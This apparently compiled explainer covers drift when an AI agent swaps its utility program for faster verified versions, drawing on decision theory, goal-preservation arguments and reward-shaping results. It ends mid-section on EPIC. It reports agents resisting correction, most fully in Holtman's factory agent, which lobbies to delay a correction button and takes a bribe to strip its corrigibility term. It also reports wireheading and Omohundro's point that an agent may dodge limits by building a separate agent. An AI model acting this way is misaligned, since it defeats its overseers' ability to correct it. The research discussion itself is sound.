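# Replacing an AI agent's utility computation with verified faster versions, and the risk of drift

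## The utility function, its specification and the program that computes it

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. An agent is any person or machine that chooses among options. A machine that chooses by a utility function needs a program to compute the numbers, and that program may be slow. If the designers or the machine itself write a faster one, the machine can compare far more options in the same time. The speed helps only if the new program gives outcomes the numbers they should have. A small error may make no difference, or it may change a choice. After many replacements, each slightly wrong, the machine may be working towards something that nobody asked for. This gradual departure from the first version is called drift, and the problem is how to make the program faster without causing it.

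### Choosing by expected utility

An agent rarely knows which outcome an option will bring. Decision theory handles this with a weighted average. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given the act, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

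The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If staying dry with free hands had a utility of 15, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 6, and the walker would leave it, even though the outcomes would rank the same.

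Decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preferences, which need not be selfish. A machine's designers may try to decide which outcomes should get high utilities, and they may also pick the scale. Dividing every utility in the umbrella case by ten makes the comparison 0.5 against 0.4 and leaves the choice unchanged. A scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best is convenient because an error of 0.01 is one hundredth of the range.

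The walker has two acts and three outcomes to consider, while a planning machine may have millions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes most optimization as a variant of one pattern, in which a function scores each input in a space and a search looks for an input that scores highly. In the simplest machine of this kind, the search runs the utility program once for each outcome it considers, so the program's speed limits how many outcomes the machine can consider.

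### Specification, implementation and representation

People use "the utility function" to mean at least three different things, so they can misunderstand each other when they argue about replacement.

Suppose a machine designs timetables for a railway, and an outcome is one complete day of simulated traffic. The designers want an outcome's utility to be the share of passengers, among those who board a train, who arrive within five minutes of the advertised time. Once made exact, that definition is the specification, the mathematical statement of which number each outcome should get. It doesn't include a method for computing that number.

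The implementation is the program, running on real hardware, that is meant to compute the specification. One program might follow every passenger through the day, while a faster one with the same specification might group passengers who take the same trains and calculate the arrival time once per group. Either can deviate from the specification because of a programming mistake or rounding. A memory fault can also change a result without changing the source code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, notes that any physical hardware is error-prone and that a realistic self-improving machine should allow for this. People disagree about whether a strong search would seek out the outcomes that trigger such faults.

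The representation is whatever the search procedure receives. It may be just the ability to run the program and read its output, the program's source code, or a simpler formula fitted to earlier scores. The search finds outcomes that score highly by the representation. If the representation is a fitted formula, even a flawless implementation doesn't guide the search unless it is used to check the results. If the search can only run the program, any faults in the implementation affect the search, and the specification influences it only through the program.

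A specification can determine a number that nobody knows yet, so a new program's output cannot always be compared with it directly. *Embedded Agency* discusses this problem as logical uncertainty, in which an agent might know the true physics of its world and the world's initial state but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. A mathematician may be able to prove that a program matches its specification without running it. Without such a proof, the best available reference for checking later programs is the original, meaning the first implementation. The original may have mistakes, and a replacement that matches it perfectly will repeat them.

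### One second and one millisecond

Suppose the original program takes one second to score an outcome on the scale from 0 to 1, and a proposed replacement takes one millisecond. In a day's search, the original can score 86,400 outcomes and the replacement 86.4 million.

Suppose the railway's machine tries each timetable on 864 simulated days, with different weather and breakdowns, to estimate the timetable's expected utility. The original program lets it compare 100 timetables in 24 hours, while the replacement lets it compare 100,000. If the scores are right, the best of the 100,000 is likely to be better than the best of the 100.

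The same ratio makes the scores hard to check. Running the original on every outcome that the replacement scores in one day would take 86.4 million seconds, or 1,000 days. A faster check requires reasoning about the code or comparing the two programs on a sample of outcomes. If the check uses a sample, the original will never score most of the outcomes that the machine considers.

A discrepancy is the difference between the numbers that two utility computations give to the same outcome. If the original returns 0.700 for some day of traffic and the replacement returns 0.702, the discrepancy on that outcome is 0.002. An equivalence check is the proof, test or comparison that a replacement must pass before it goes into service. Its tolerance, written ε, is the largest discrepancy it allows. With ε = 0.01, the replacement passes on this outcome, but it may still exceed the tolerance on others.

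### The replacement procedure

The procedure is a loop:

1. The designers, or the machine itself, propose a faster program.
2. The checker fixes the exact code of the candidate, the program that will serve as the reference, and the tolerance.
3. The checker compares the candidate with the reference, either by a proof that covers every outcome or by tests on some of them.
4. If the candidate passes, the machine installs it. If it fails, or if the check runs out of time, the program in use stays.
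5. The next proposal starts from whichever program is now in use.

The rest of the cycle depends on step 2. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar cycle for machine-learning systems, with statistical evidence in place of proof. The protocol must freeze both the candidate and the version in use before the deciding evidence comes in, and may adopt a candidate only if the evidence is about that exact candidate. Evidence about one trained model, for instance, does not certify the training method that produced it. Similarly, a check on one version of a utility program does not cover a version that someone tidied up afterwards.

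*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the self-improvement loop to an automated gate that takes the current program p and a candidate q, and must always halt with a 1 to accept the candidate or a 0 to reject it. In practice the gate might be a suite of tests, an automated code reviewer or a reward model, which is a program that scores a system's outputs. The paper calls a gate sound if it never accepts a candidate that fails to improve on the current program, and complete if it never rejects one that does improve on it. Both ideas also apply to checking whether a new utility program is equivalent to the old one. An unsound check can accept a program that changes the machine's goal, while an incomplete check can leave the machine slower than it needs to be but doesn't change its goal.

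However, these gates test for improvement, as does Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. A new utility program must instead produce the same numbers, or nearly the same, in less time. A test for improvement needs a fixed measure, but here the measure itself is being replaced. The candidate program cannot serve as that measure, because a program that returned 1 for every outcome would run extremely fast and give its own adoption a perfect score.

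Schmidhuber compares his own method with Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH, which is the closest match in his paper to replacing a utility computation with verified faster versions. HSEARCH starts from a formal specification of a function and searches through proofs in order of size for programs that provably compute that function for every input within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best proven time bound for the current input. The specification stays fixed while the program that computes it can change, as in a careful replacement of a utility computation. However, HSEARCH is a theoretical result, and its fixed overhead may be enormous.

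### What changes and what may stay fixed

Replacement changes the utility computation in use, while the checker, the tolerance and a stored copy of the original can all stay the same. Wu and colleagues draw a similar boundary between what the system may modify (a model, a training procedure or the code for a task) and a "protected verification layer". This layer contains the evaluator, the access to test data, the code that issues certificates and a running total of the error risk the system has used up. Candidates can neither rewrite nor bypass it. Changing the layer or the target of the evaluation needs a separate argument, and a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorize the change. If a machine's utility computation also serves as its evaluator, replacing it changes the protected layer, so their guarantee does not cover the replacement without further argument.

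Schmidhuber, by contrast, lets a Gödel machine modify any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. He allows this for the sake of speed, because a hardwired proof searcher can never remove its own inefficiencies. He estimates that these typically slow methods such as HSEARCH by far more than a factor of 10^1000. A fixed checker may therefore stay slow forever, but if the machine can speed up its checker, the checker's replacements also need to be checked for drift.

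The original program is easy to keep but slow to run. It takes one second per outcome, a thousand times longer than the program it would be checking. Once a fast program is in use, it is tempting to compare the next candidate with that one instead, because the comparison is much faster. But the tolerance then limits only the difference between each program and the one before it, so the last program in the series could differ from the first by much more.

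### A scattered subject

No single text appears to set out the whole idea. Decision theory defines expected utility, and program verification provides methods for proving that code meets a specification. Researchers who study self-modifying agents ask whether such an agent would choose to keep its goal. Others study when two reward functions, the scoring rules used to train learning systems, lead to the same behaviour, and still others study how to specify what people value. Some of the most direct arguments about faulty utility programs are in forum debates.

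Moser and colleagues survey earlier work on what programs can decide about other programs, on agents that must trust more capable successors, and on how a proxy for a goal fails when a system optimizes it. They remark that earlier decision-theoretic work on self-modification took the evaluation of outcomes as given, whereas they ask whether any procedure that halts can carry it out. Much of what can be said about replacing a utility computation therefore has to come from results about related problems. A theorem about updates that improve an agent need not hold for updates that are supposed to leave its goal unchanged.

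Three questions remain. The first is when a faster program counts as the same as the original. A railway program that groups passengers may differ from the original in the tenth decimal place, and one that samples them may differ in the second. A third may return quite different numbers but still rank every pair of timetables correctly.

It also matters whether differences add up across replacements. A discrepancy of 0.002 is slight, but fifty of them in the same direction come to 0.1, a tenth of the scale. Even a single replacement can do damage when the agent searches over many outcomes, because a machine that examines 86.4 million outcomes has a thousand times as many chances to find one whose score is far too high as a machine that examines 86,400.

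The original may also not be worth preserving. The railway's specification counts only the passengers who board a train, so a timetable that leaves crowds on the platforms can score a perfect 1 if the few who board arrive on time. A replacement that agrees with the original on every outcome keeps this mistake, and lets the machine evaluate a thousand times as many outcomes, among which it could find a timetable that exploits the mistake.

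## Why an agent would speed up its utility computation, and when it would keep the goal unchanged

An agent that can rewrite its own software has a good reason to make it faster, because every later decision benefits. It also has a reason to leave its goal alone, because a future version with a different goal would work towards different outcomes. Replacing the utility program with a faster one that gives exactly the same numbers is consistent with both reasons, but they may conflict when the new program is much faster and slightly wrong.

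### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification, and to protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption. The reasoning appears in short form in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper. Its steps are roughly these:

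1. An intelligent agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Rewriting its own software is one of those possible actions.
3. The agent judges a rewrite by the goal it has now.
4. A future version with a different goal would pursue that goal, and would usually achieve less of the present one.
5. The agent therefore avoids rewrites that change its goal.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates it with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine compares the two goals while its goal is still to make paperclips, so it picks the one that would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the paperclip goal.

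The same premises explain why the agent wants speed. Omohundro points out that a more efficient algorithm improves the agent's performance for the rest of its existence, while a rewrite that subtly changes its goal could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. He therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely before they change anything. He also expects them to state their goals explicitly, since designers may have left those goals implicit in an algorithm. This would help with replacement, because a checker can hardly compare a new program with an unstated goal.

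A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. It gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also predicts that such systems will store their data redundantly, in different places and with error detection. Such an agent might keep copies of its original utility program even after it stopped using that program.

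### Two formal versions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a short proof. In his model an agent follows a policy, a rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses both the next action and the policy to follow afterwards. An agent that never modifies itself simply chooses the same policy every time. The value of a policy π after a history h is

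v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, a′ and π′ are the action and next policy that π chooses, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The last term averages over the observations that might follow the action. The agent picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. The calculation uses the same utility function u throughout, which expresses the third step of Omohundro's argument mathematically.

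According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, this agent never changes its policy. To switch, it would need a new policy with a strictly higher value than its current one, and so a strictly higher value after at least one possible observation. But at that point the current policy already picks the best available pair, including any pair the new policy could pick, so the new policy can't do better.

The proof assumes that the rest of the world can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Hibbard thinks the second assumption is reasonable because a change takes effort. However, computation takes no time in his model, so two programs that make the same choices have the same value even if one is a thousand times faster. An agent running the slower one would not switch. Hibbard notes that the framework leaves out the agent's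 physical implementation, which an agent may want to change to gain computing resources. He suggests giving the agent a model of its own implementation so that it can predict what such changes would do.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which kinds of agent the argument applies to by comparing three ways of valuing an action that might also modify the agent.

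A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so it does best by adopting a function that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, the most that any actions could yield. The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types in a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The program can then get maximum utility without winning.

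An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but it assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses actions. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. It would also see no benefit in a faster utility program, because it doesn't foresee that its later choices would improve.

A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts how its modified self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the first policy's, according to the original utility function. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent meets both conditions.

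This improves on Hibbard's result because the realistic agent's modifications are essentially harmless however it breaks ties. The agent can therefore accept a faster program that leaves its behaviour the same. Everitt and colleagues mention such changes as a reason not to punish all self-modification in the utility function, but add that it may be hard to write a function that permits these changes and no others.

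The theorem's guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. A later policy may act badly in situations the agent should never reach, so a replacement could be wrong about many outcomes without breaking the guarantee. The theorem also assumes the agent knows what each modification would do and that its first policy is optimal. A railway machine that can compare only 100 timetables a day doesn't meet this condition, and an agent that did meet it would gain little from a faster utility program. For an agent that optimizes imperfectly, small errors may grow over time.

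### How much speed is worth

Utility programs may not be slow enough to need replacing. In a forum debate about which drives would survive self-modification, a software developer argued that calculating utility precisely inherently takes a lot of computation, and that an AI acts better if it works faster. Another participant replied that utility functions are simple, and that speeding them up without evidence of a problem was "premature optimisation", a common mistake in programming.

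Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of utility. A chess program's evaluator scores a single position and can be quick. The utility of a move depends on all the positions that might follow, so it takes more computation the more accurate the programmer wants it to be. The second participant was mostly talking about the evaluator, and the developer about the move. The developer also pointed out that simulating a real-world outcome may itself take a lot of computation. The railway machine has both problems, since each simulated day is slow to score and each timetable needs hundreds of simulated days.

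The developer mainly suggested comparing options instead of calculating exact numbers where a comparison would be enough. He had once written software that drew rock wherever a slow function fell below zero and air everywhere else. Only the function's sign affected the picture, so he rewrote the function to stop as soon as the sign was certain. An agent could likewise compare two options by skipping whatever they have in common and stopping once one is clearly better.

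Suppose the railway machine has tested two timetables on 700 of their 864 days, and their scores total 630 and 450. The first leads by 180, and the second can gain at most 1 on each of the 164 remaining days, so the machine can stop with no risk of choosing the wrong one. If it stopped as soon as it was fairly sure, it would save more time but would sometimes be wrong.

The other participant objected that such a program gives the agent no number to store and compare with other options later. He also warned that optimized code is often harder to understand, and recommended writing simple software first, then measuring which parts are slow. The developer answered that measurement can miss the largest gains. In a programming contest he had entered, the organizers took about ten hours to render a reference image by firing simulated light rays at random. The contestants had ten seconds, but the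 best ones got more accurate images by firing the rays in organized patterns. Measuring the organizers' program would have shown which steps were slow, but not that a different method was far better.

The developer has the better argument when simulating outcomes takes a lot of computation, but the objection about clarity matters more for a utility program than for most software. If a programmer or a checker can't follow the faster code, it is harder to show that it still computes the same thing.

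### Bribery in a simulated car factory

A large enough benefit can outweigh an agent's reason to preserve its goal. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, showed this with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent predicts perfectly and searches every possible course of action, so none of its choices are mistakes.

The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the people in the simulation press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on the reward for each petrol car is −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to delay the button press. By default, it lobbies because the button lowers its future rewards.

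Everitt and colleagues had warned that a realistic agent resists its designers when they try to fix a badly specified utility function. Holtman wanted an agent that would accept correction through a button that switches it to new rewards. When someone presses the button, his design adds a term to the agent's reward. This term equals the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the value it expects under the new rewards. The agent then gains nothing by delaying or hastening the press, and in the simulations it stopped lobbying to influence the timing.

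The agent was indifferent to this one change but still had a reason to protect the rest of its reward function. Holtman tested this by offering it an action that built the usual number of cars and also altered one of the rewards. The agent was indifferent to raising the pre-press reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5, because petrol cars, at 2, were still better. It refused to raise that reward to 2, since its successor might then build either kind. It would also let the post-press reward for petrol cars rise from −2 to 0.5, but not to 1. The agent was protecting its future choices, so it accepted even large changes to the rewards if those choices stayed the same.

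In another simulation, a character called the Bribal Cat offered the agent extra petrol cars if it removed the payment from its reward function. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. Its successor, whose reward function no longer included the payment, immediately resumed lobbying. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that nothing in the environment responds to the agent's self-modifications.

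Holtman then subtracted 10,000 from the agent's reward whenever it changed its reward function. The agent now refused to make the change for 5,004 petrol cars but accepted 5,006. Each car is worth 2 units of reward, so the penalty had raised the number needed by 5,000. He warns against making the penalty larger, because the agent might then devote many resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and an attacker could extort cars from it by threatening to alter the function. A penalty for any change to the code would also discourage the agent from switching to a faster program that computed the same thing.

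Holtman also imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles the reward function no matter what the agent does, so no design can preserve the goal in that case.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro names three circumstances in which an agent might want to change its utility function. All three arise because the function exists physically in the world. *Rational agents have universal drives* calls such situations "rare and artificial".

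In one of them, the utility function refers to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero, the agent should overwrite that function with zero. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent.

An agent might also delete portions of its utility function that it believes it will never use, if the function takes up a lot of storage. Omohundro considers this unlikely too. He discusses only storage, but the same reasoning extends easily to running time. Miller and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof either way, it can drop the irrelevant half to save memory.

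Deleting such code preserves the goal only if the agent is right about what it will never need. For example, a railway machine might remove the code that scores connections with a ferry after the ferry company closes. If the ferry reopens, the shortened program will give the wrong numbers for every day with ferry traffic. An agent that doesn't care about keeping its goal could even replace its utility function with something easier to compress, just to free up memory, as a commenter in another forum discussion imagined.

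Omohundro's remaining circumstance involves other agents. An agent may be better off if it really wants revenge on anyone who harms it, even when taking revenge harms the agent too, and if potential attackers know this. Miller and colleagues devote most of their paper to such cases. They argue that an agent may serve its present goal better by changing that goal than by changing only its behaviour, because others may react to the goal itself. They imagine a villain who can read the agent's utility function and threatens to destroy everything it values unless it changes the function.

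Gentler examples work the same way. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by paying, and Alice can foresee this. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking its word, she can trust the promise. In a negotiation over how to split $100, where both sides get nothing if they disagree, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing.

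These cases arise only when other agents matter and can at least partly observe the utility function. Hibbard's proof excludes them by assuming that the environment can't read the program. These cases also give an agent a reason other than speed to rewrite its utility program. In the paper's opening story, an AI makes the algorithm behind its utility function easier for people to understand, while a plain description of its goal stays the same.

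Miller and colleagues also show how a series of such changes can go wrong. An agent that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives half weight to each. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. The first agent accepted both changes and now works against its original goal. To prevent this, it could have made its first change on the condition that every later change also be an improvement according to all its past utility functions. But potential allies might then trust its new goal less.

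### Two rules for accepting a replacement

Suppose an agent has a fixed time to find a plan. With its original utility program, it finds one worth 0.80. With a faster program, it can search further and finds a plan that the faster program scores at 0.90. The faster program is not exact, but the checker has shown that it can overstate the plan's utility by at most 0.04, a bound that depends on the tolerance. The second plan is therefore worth at least 0.86 by the original program's standard.

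The agent could adopt only replacements that are equivalent to the original. Taken strictly, this rule makes it reject the faster program and settle for 0.80. It could instead adopt any replacement with a positive expected gain, measured by the original utility function. It would then accept the faster program, because the expected gain is at least 0.06.

In the goal-preservation argument, the agent judges a rewrite by its present goal. This supports the second rule, because 0.86 is better than 0.80 by that goal. The agent values the outcomes its utility program scores highly and has no separate reason to value the program. Goal preservation alone therefore doesn't require the rewrite to be exact. Holtman's agent followed the same rule when it took the bribe, and its choice was correct by the reward function it gave up.

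The best argument for the stricter rule is that the agent may be wrong about the gain. Suppose there is some chance that the checker made a mistake, the bound of 0.04 is false, and the plan is worth nothing. Under the second rule, the agent would still choose the faster program if that chance were below about 7 per cent. At 6 per cent, the expected value is 0.94 × 0.86, or about 0.81, only slightly more than the agent could have got safely.

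Wrongly accepting a new program is also worse than wrongly rejecting one. A wrong rejection only leaves the agent slow for a while, but an accepted program will score later plans too, so the agent could lose the means to notice its error. The expected gain is harder to establish than equivalence, because the agent must predict which plans the faster search will find in situations that haven't arisen yet, and how good those plans will actually be. An equivalence check only has to compare two programs. An agent that doubts its own forecasts could therefore decide, by its original utility function, that the strict rule of requiring equivalence will serve it better over time.

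The strict rule would also have stopped the Cat at any price, without a penalty for an attacker to exploit. But the rule works better if the agent accepts the reasons for it. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system will treat barriers to self-modification as problems to solve, for instance by building a separate agent to run the computations it is forbidden to run itself. An agent that saw no point in the strict rule could leave its official utility program untouched and let another program make most of its decisions.

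The agent can also get much of the benefit without replacing its utility program, by searching with the faster program and then scoring the most promising plans with the original. For the railway machine, checking one timetable with the original takes 864 seconds. If the original gives at least 0.86 to the plan that the faster program scored at 0.90, the agent can use that plan and keep the original as its utility program. This works only if the agent has the time and computing power to run the original on a shortlist, and it misses any good plan that the faster program scores too low to make the shortlist.

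## What counts as an equivalent utility computation

An agent that accepts only equivalent replacements needs a definition of equivalence. A strict definition requires both programs to return the same number for every outcome, which rules out a program that only rounds differently or expresses the same preferences on a different scale. Looser definitions allow more programs, some of them much faster, but also more changes in what the agent does.

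### Five relations

Suppose the railway machine's original program gives 0 to the worst possible day of traffic, 0.6 to an ordinary day and 1 to a perfect day. Each replacement in this table matches the original in a different sense.

| Relation to the original | Worst day | Ordinary day | Perfect day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every outcome | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Same up to a positive scale factor and a constant | 5 | 6.2 | 7 |
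| Same ranking of sure outcomes | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Same choice among the options the agent will face | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Same within a tolerance of 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The program that returns 5, 6.2 and 7 doubles each original number and adds 5. The one that returns 0, 0.36 and 1 squares it. The program that returns 0.6, 0 and 1 ranks the worst day above an ordinary one, but this doesn't change the choices of a machine that can always bring about a perfect day.

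When each option's outcome is certain, the first four relations run from strictest to loosest. Tolerance doesn't fit into this order. A program that doubles every score and adds 5 preserves all the original's preferences but fails any small tolerance. A program within the tolerance can still reverse the ranking of two days that the original scores at 0.700 and 0.701.

### Rankings and risk

Programmers often save time by computing something simpler that puts the options in the right order. For instance, a program can find the nearest station by comparing squared distances, which avoids taking square roots. If the railway's original utility program ended by taking a square root, a replacement that skipped this step would return the square of each original number.

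This shortcut can change the machine's choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a cautious timetable guarantees an ordinary day, while a tightly packed one gives an even chance of a perfect day or the worst one. The original program scores the cautious timetable at 0.6 and the packed one at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Squaring lowers the cautious timetable's score to 0.36 but leaves the packed one's at 0.5, so the machine switches to the packed timetable. The new program still ranks every pair of days correctly, but the machine chooses between timetables by averaging the scores of the days each might produce.

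*Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that the replacement also has to preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. In the original, the gap between the worst day and an ordinary one is 0.6, and the gap between an ordinary day and a perfect one is 0.4. Doubling the utilities and adding 5 makes the gaps 1.2 and 0.8, which keeps their proportion. Squaring the original utilities changes the proportion, because the gaps become 0.36 and 0.64.

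If a program multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds b, the expected utility of every gamble changes from EU to a · EU + b, so the gambles stay in the same order. No other change to the utilities keeps every possible gamble in the same order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey had already pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utilities than its ranking of outcomes does.

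A checker can use such choices to find a difference that doesn't show up in rankings. With the original program, the machine is indifferent between an ordinary day and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a perfect day and a 40 per cent chance of the worst day. With the squared program, it would accept the gamble whenever the chance of a perfect day was above 36 per cent.

A change of scale is harmless only if the machine applies it everywhere. Suppose the machine has stored a score of 0.80 for yesterday's timetable, and a new program that doubles each score and adds 5 gives today's timetable 6.4. Today's timetable is worse, because 6.4 corresponds to 0.70 on the old scale, but comparing the scores directly would rank it higher. The machine would also have to convert any fixed threshold, such as a rule to reject timetables below 0.5.

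### Agreement on the best option

Requiring the two programs to agree only on which option is best can go wrong if that option later becomes unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

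Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent for a given purpose, such as finding the best policy, if both give the same result. Finding the best policy in a fixed environment tolerates more differences between reward functions than almost any other use they examine. But when chance affects the results of actions, a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't provide enough information to find the best policy.

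They also warn that learning algorithms don't always find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. Similarly, if the railway machine can try only 100 timetables, it may never try the best one, and its choice then depends on how the program ranks the others.

### What a tolerance guarantees

A tolerance allows the two programs to disagree, even about which option is best, as long as the utilities they compute stay close. This limits regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available, as scored by the original program.

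Suppose that the two programs never differ by more than ε on any outcome. If an option is a gamble, its expected utility is an average over outcomes, so the two expected utilities also differ by at most ε. Write U for the original's expected utility and W for the replacement's. Let b be the best option by the original and c the option that the replacement scores highest. Then

U(b) ≤ W(b) + ε ≤ W(c) + ε ≤ U(c) + 2ε

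The first inequality holds because the replacement's score for b is at most ε too low. The middle one holds because c has the replacement's highest score, and the last because the replacement's score for c is at most ε too high. Choosing c therefore gives a utility at most 2ε below that of b, as measured by the original computation.

With ε = 0.02, the machine loses at most 0.04. Suppose the original scores two timetables at 0.70 and 0.67, and the replacement scores them at 0.68 and 0.69. The machine picks the second and loses 0.03. It could lose the full 0.04 if the original scored them at 0.70 and 0.66 and the replacement scored both at 0.68, since the machine might pick the second when the scores are tied.

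By the same reasoning, if the replacement scores one timetable more than 0.04 above all the others, the original would choose that timetable too. The machine needs to run the original only when the lead is 0.04 or less.

An imperfect search adds its own loss. If the search finds an option that the replacement scores within 0.01 of the highest score available, the total regret is at most 0.05. Errors that are all in one direction cause less loss. If the replacement always scores outcomes between 0 and 0.02 too high, the machine can lose at most 0.02, and if it scores every outcome exactly 0.02 too high, the machine loses nothing.

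The 2ε limit holds only if every discrepancy is within the tolerance. An average discrepancy of 0.02 does not guarantee the limit, because the machine may choose one of the few options with a large error.

The right tolerance also depends on how much the options differ. If every timetable on offer scores between 0.49 and 0.51, a program that reverses their order can pass with ε = 0.02, and the machine will choose the worst one. It loses only 0.02, but that is the full difference between the best and worst timetables. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that if all the values of a reward function are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference. The designers should therefore compare the tolerance with the differences between options that the machine can actually bring about, which may cover only a small part of the scale.

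### Decisions made in steps

Many agents collect rewards as they act, instead of getting a single score at the end. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each state that an action might lead to. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ as in Hibbard's model.

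In this setting, two reward functions can disagree about nearly every transition and still rank all policies the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It doesn't change the best policies, because the extra terms along a path add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state s₀. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the path continues, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does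 after it starts.

Bonuses that don't follow this formula can change what the agent does. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back takes away the 3 bonus points, and the pair of steps loses 2 points, as it did originally.

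Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potentials to conservative fields in physics. For example, a walker on a hill who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended, whatever route they took. Likewise, without discounting, shaping with a potential adds no net reward around a loop.

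Shaping can also make an agent faster. Klassen points out that if each state's potential equals the highest return the agent could get from there, the best return after shaping is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. Designers rarely know these values in advance, but a good estimate may help. The shaped program might take as long as the original to score a transition, but the agent could need fewer scores to find a good policy. A check that required the shaped program to give the same or nearly the same number as the original for each transition would reject it.

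Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number may lead to worse policies, unless the designers know more about the environment. A checker with no information about how actions lead to new states can therefore allow only shaping and positive scaling.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A checker needs to ignore such harmless differences and still detect the ones that change behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this purpose, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It starts by converting each reward function into a standard form:

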